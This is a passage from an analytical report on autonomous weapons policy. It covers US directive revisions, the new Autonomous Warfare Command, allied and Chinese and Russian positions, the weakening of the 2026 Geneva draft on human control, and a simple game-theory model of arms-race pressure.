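CSIS wants the revised directive's definition of an autonomous weapon to include any agent, whether in a munition or in headquarters software, that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. This would cover a program that sends its choices straight to armed drones, but not Maven as officers used it in Iran, because a person approved each target. CSIS also argues for faster progress, saying that Russia learns from every engagement and that the United States cannot match this by deliberating.

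Just Security favors keeping the current categories and defining them more precisely. It asks the department to explain how tightly bounded a "specific target group" must be and where "agentic warfare" fits. The AI company Scale AI uses that term for software agents that plan, test and carry out actions in several steps. The department could clarify both points without Congress. Clearer categories would help operators who launch drones at a tank formation that then scatters, but they would not give operators more time or information.

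Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the update because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. But he saw an opening for Congress to protect the human role in decisions to use force, and the department cannot rewrite a law. The July bill, the HALO Act and the five-second rule that Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed are all attempts to set a legal minimum.

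The usual objection is that laws go out of date. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator from South Dakota, said that new inventions could make a policy outdated within six months. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general who supports oversight by Congress, worries that lawmakers will be slow to loosen restrictions as the software improves. The objection applies more to a technical definition, or a rule that only non-AI sources count, than to a duty to keep records or to tell operators how old their data is. Operators will need to know how old an image is however good the software becomes.

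### A command for autonomous warfare

While the directive waited, Hegseth began reorganising the forces that would use these weapons. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that on 30 September he announced a command to bring the military's drone work together. A later article, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), reports that the department plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command partly working by 1 October 2027. A new command of this kind needs authority from Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if no legislation came.

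The memo, dated 30 November, also gives the command's approved mission, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare and work with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". The mission includes "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than the United States does. It does not mention oversight, human judgment or testing.

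Mission statements are short, and Directive 3000.09 still applies to the command even though its statement leaves out oversight. The omission matters more if the command writes the manuals. The Senate committee's bill would permit a similar command and, according to the Arms Control Association, make it responsible for doctrine and joint training. Its staff would then have a large part in deciding what operators learn about when to distrust a weapon.

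In its budget request for fiscal 2027, the department asked for roughly $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office that CSIS wanted at the centre of the new command. It also proposed cutting the budget of the operational testing office by two-thirds. Under the Senate committee's framework, the testing office would have to establish that autonomous weapons work as expected against an enemy who adapts.

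## What other militaries promise, and the talks in Geneva

American forces often fight beside allies who follow different rules. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army site, imagines an Australian commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's software has recommended. The commander asks the legal officer, "Are we operating to their standard or ours?" The strike goes well, but the commander is still thinking about the question six months later.

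### Three allied standards

Britain's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, promises "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". Campaigners use the first phrase, while the second is much closer to the American standard. Involvement can mean setting a weapon's limits beforehand. The policy gives the example of a ship that may have to fire at incoming hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react.

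JSP 936, issued in November 2024, sets out the British Ministry of Defence's rules on AI and calls for "appropriate human oversight". Staff must follow its first part, which is a directive. The ministry's main organisations must each name a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is safe and works as intended.

NATO's 2021 principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and state that "clear human responsibility shall apply". They also call for a way to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. On a literal reading, "human" modifies "responsibility" but not "judgment", so an ally could largely comply by naming an accountable officer.

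Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 requires lawfulness, values-based principles and proportionate controls. It does not yet specify what a commander should check before approving a target that software has proposed.

| | What people must do | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, JSP 936 | Named officers answer for AI; teams produce risk assessments and assurance evidence | Binding inside the ministry |
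| NATO principles | Each ally assigns responsibility under its own rules | Political commitment |
| Australia, 2026 policy | Lawyers review new weapons; no published standard for operators | Departmental policy, but the legal review is a treaty duty |

None of these texts sets a minimum time for a decision or a maximum number of weapons per person. According to an article in The Cove, Australian commanders in a coalition must in practice work to whatever standard the partner has built into the targeting tool. If so, the design of an American tool's screen may influence an Australian strike more than Australian policy does. The article's suggested remedies include a second authority for AI-recommended strikes that carry a high risk to civilians, and a spoken check in which the commander repeats the model's name, its confidence score and the source of its data.

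### China's narrow ban

In official documents, the Chinese government also predicts that machines will change the pace of war. The government's English version of its 2019 defence white paper says that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". The Chinese term, *zhinenghua*, is usually translated as "intelligentized" and means warfare in which AI is used throughout sensing, command and weapons.

How much control Chinese commanders would give up is harder to establish, and English readers depend on Western summaries. Elsa Kania, an American researcher, reported in her 2017 study *Battlefield Singularity* that Chen Hanghui, of a Chinese army command college, predicted that the human brain would eventually be unable to keep up and that people would have to leave most decisions to machines. This is one officer's forecast rather than doctrine, and two Americans made much the same forecast that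 year, which they called hyperwar.

Western analysts also point to Chinese complaints that some officers cannot judge a situation or make operational decisions. Leaders who believe this have an extra reason to want decision software. But the Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which probably gives it a reason to be wary of machines that act alone.

At the United Nations, China has offered to ban what it calls "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Its 2022 working paper gives them five features:

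- They are lethal.
- No person intervenes at any stage of the task.
- Nobody can stop them once they have started.
- They kill regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- They learn by themselves and develop beyond what people expected.

A weapon must have all five features to be covered. The Harpy would not be covered, because it attacks only radars and doesn't learn. Nor would any weapon with a working off switch. The law of war already forbids weapons with the fourth feature, and probably no army would want them.

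The same paper describes "acceptable" weapons as always under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time. That is stricter than the American directive, and a drone that has lost its radio link would not meet that standard. Most of the weapons in dispute fall into a large gap between China's two categories.

### Russia's position and its drones

Russia told a UN meeting in September 2026 that it saw no convincing case for new limits. Its delegate said that existing law applies in full, that autonomous weapons can reduce harm, and that human control is important but its "specific forms and methods" are for each state to decide. The source is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of the English interpretation and not an official record.

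A person still chooses the target for most Russian strike drones. Operators of the Lancet, a loitering munition widely used in Ukraine, normally pick targets on video. If Ukrainian intelligence is right, the V2U selects targets without an operator. Russia could argue that whoever launched the V2U exercised control by choosing where to send it, and American officials use similar reasoning about their own weapons. Because Russia reserves the right to decide what counts as control, no weapon it fields could contradict its stated position.

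### What the Geneva draft asked of operators

These governments debate autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 parties. Decisions require consensus, so any party can block one. In 2023 the parties told a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", a term that left open whether the result would be legally binding.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' draft of 18 December, stated that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" to keep the use and effects of these weapons lawful. It said that states should limit the types of target, the time, the area and the number of engagements. It also said that a weapon should not significantly change its own mission without human involvement, and that there should be a way to deactivate it in time or make it self-destruct. Other clauses covered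 understandable screens, training and automation bias.

The limit on engagements would have added a check that the US directive lacks. Suppose 40 drones are attacking vehicles in one area, and their software mistakes a local make of lorry for a missile launcher. If the drones must stop after five engagements until a person has looked at the results, the operator has a chance to notice the mistake before the other 35 attack. If only time and area are limited, all 40 could make the same mistake.

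The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to keep the draft as a minimum and make it stricter. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and for all others to be limited to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. That limit would exclude objects whose use can change, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may carry schoolchildren by the afternoon.

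### What dropped out in September

The experts adopted their final report on 4 September 2026, after the text became much shorter in the last week. Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in a South Korean weekly, compares the final report with the June draft. The final report no longer included the limit on the number of engagements or the clauses on weapons that change their own mission and on reviewing weapons after modification.

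The ban on using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit was also removed from the draft. The United States argued that the ban repeated a more general rule. Israel said the law requires a reasonable estimate based on the information available, and does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects before using it. Austria replied that the clause had been in the draft for a long time without objection.

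States also removed a requirement that these weapons be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Russia, India and Israel called some of the terms unclear. Turkey said that nobody could demand absolute predictability of a system that learns, and Pakistan replied that nobody had demanded it. A delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of traceability as keeping records that let people reconstruct what a weapon did. The US Senate committee's framework has a similar provision, so traceability is probably clear enough to use as a requirement.

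The sharpest argument was over changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". The new wording attaches "human" only to judgment, so the control might belong to a machine. The year before, Pakistan had defined judgment as deciding whether a target is lawful and the expected harm acceptable, and control as being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack.

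Britain defended the change by saying that armed forces control weapons in many ways, and that direct human action is only one of them. Israel said the old phrase was easily read as requiring continuous supervision. Singapore objected on practical grounds to a related proposal that people should keep the ability to act on their judgment throughout an operation. Its delegate said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and a person could hardly intervene meaningfully. These statements appear in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), which is also an automatic transcript.

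An exception for missile defence would have addressed Singapore's valid point about missiles. The Red Cross told the same session that the law requires control over a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily direct control over the weapon itself. Under that view, an air-defence crew can comply by choosing where and when to switch on the automatic mode, which is close to what Britain and Israel said they wanted.

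### A definition wider than the American one

The experts did agree, after more than ten years, on a definition of the weapons they were discussing. It covers weapons and other components that, operating together, are "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by the operator.

The word "capable" is important because the chair recorded, in a session the United Nations transcribed, that a system's abilities count rather than its designers' intentions. The US directive classifies systems partly by intended use, so a drone whose crews have orders not to use its search mode could count as semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous in the Geneva talks.

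The chair read "specific group of targets" to mean targets that people have picked out themselves, which is how the Pentagon has read its own similar phrase since 2023.

EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the wording could cover a sensor or an analysis program merely because it might supply data to such a weapon. The definition would then include the headquarters software that the US directive leaves out, though it is unclear whether anyone intended this. The text is also not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" sets no new legal standard and does not require constant control.

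### The November conference

According to Stop Killer Robots (2026), over 70 states were ready to negotiate from the experts' text by August 2026, including 66 parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half the parties, which would be enough to win a vote but not to reach consensus.

On 22 October, 50 states, including Ireland, France, Germany, Italy, Brazil and Mexico, asked for a strict mandate to negotiate. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting, describes their plan as 25 days of talks in 2027, followed by a draft protocol. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a binding treaty negotiated within a year. Britain did not back the 50-state call.

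The review conference opened on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording changed through the last night. The proposal for a binding protocol became a proposal for an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly refused both. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the reference to prohibitions was gone.

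ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the states then agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to make it binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass might be half empty. I lean towards the more pessimistic view, because the states had already spent three years formulating elements of an instrument.

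Løvold writes for an organisation that wants a treaty, and his headline blames both Russia and the United States. But he reports that only Russia refused the final wording, though he also describes the United States gradually weakening earlier drafts. The Guardian's report also attributes the collapse to Russia, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026).

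The two governments gave different reasons. Russia said that new limits were unnecessary. The United States largely prefers each state to set its own controls under the law of war, and in September it asked for several more years of expert work on how existing rules apply. It listed the review of modified weapons among the subjects that needed more time, though the December draft already had a clause on it. The Associated Press explains both positions more simply, saying that countries developing these weapons want fewer restrictions.

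### The Political Declaration of 2023

In February 2023, a few weeks after reissuing Directive 3000.09, the United States launched its own alternative to a treaty, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It revised the text that November. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia were not among them.

The declaration covers decision-support systems as well as weapons, so it is broader in this respect than the directive. Endorsing states say they will have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses and will train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its limits and guard against automation bias. This would clearly cover an officer approving names from a program like Lavender. But the declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections or penalties. The first version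 also called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revision left this out.

The declaration's current standing is doubtful, because such declarations depend on the government that leads them and the American statement at the September meeting did not mention this one. The American delegation did propose voluntary exchanges of national practice, which is the same approach.

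### Does a faster enemy force everyone's hand?

Much of the resistance to shared rules comes from the belief that if one side removes the human check, the others must follow. A small model with invented numbers shows when this is true. Two forces each decide whether to keep the check. A force faster than its rival gains 5, and the rival loses 5. A force that drops the check loses 2 through extra mistakes.

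| A's result, B's result | B keeps the check | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the check | 0, 0 | −5, +3 |
| A drops it | +3, −5 | −2, −2 |

A gains 3 by dropping the check whatever B does, and the same holds for B. Both therefore drop it and end at −2, although both would prefer 0. So the argument from competition is also an argument for a shared rule, provided each side can tell whether the other is keeping it.

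If speed is worth only 1, the result reverses. A force that drops the check alone ends at −1, and it does better to keep the check whatever its rival does. Forces are under pressure to drop the check only where the gain from speed exceeds the harm from mistakes, and that varies by task. The gain is enormous against incoming missiles and large for a drone under jamming. A day's delay in striking a fixed address like the one in Minab would have given Iran very little.

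The most cursory reviews in recent wars had little to do with the enemy's speed. The Israeli officer who called himself a stamp of approval said he was hurrying to satisfy his superiors, not to keep up with Hamas.

Commanders can also miscalculate. Civilians on the other side suffer much of the harm from mistakes, so a force may give that harm too little weight unless the law holds it accountable. It may also overestimate the enemy. A government that loosened its own rules because of the V2U might be responding to a weapon that does less than reported.

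Verification is the main obstacle to a shared rule. Inspectors can count missiles, but a software update can turn a drone that waits for an operator's consent into one that searches for targets on its own. A limit on engagements would be almost impossible to check from outside, though it might be possible to tell from logs after an incident whether a force had kept to it.

Rules of conduct are easier to check, because the other side can see the behaviour. In the Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972, the American and Soviet navies agreed how their ships should act near each other, and neither had to reveal how its ships worked. Navies with uncrewed boats could similarly agree that no boat will fire a warning shot at a vessel merely for approaching, which would remove one step towards a flash war. Rivals can also agree when both fear a fast mistake. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping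 affirmed that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

Løvold concludes that states serious about limits must now look outside the convention, as others did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. South Africa and India warned in September against splitting the talks, because the major military powers belong to the convention. A treaty without the United States, Russia and China would not relieve the pressure between them, but it could still affect their allies. If Australia signed one, its officers could not simply adopt whatever standard came with a partner's software, and the partner would have to adapt the tool or leave them out of the strike.
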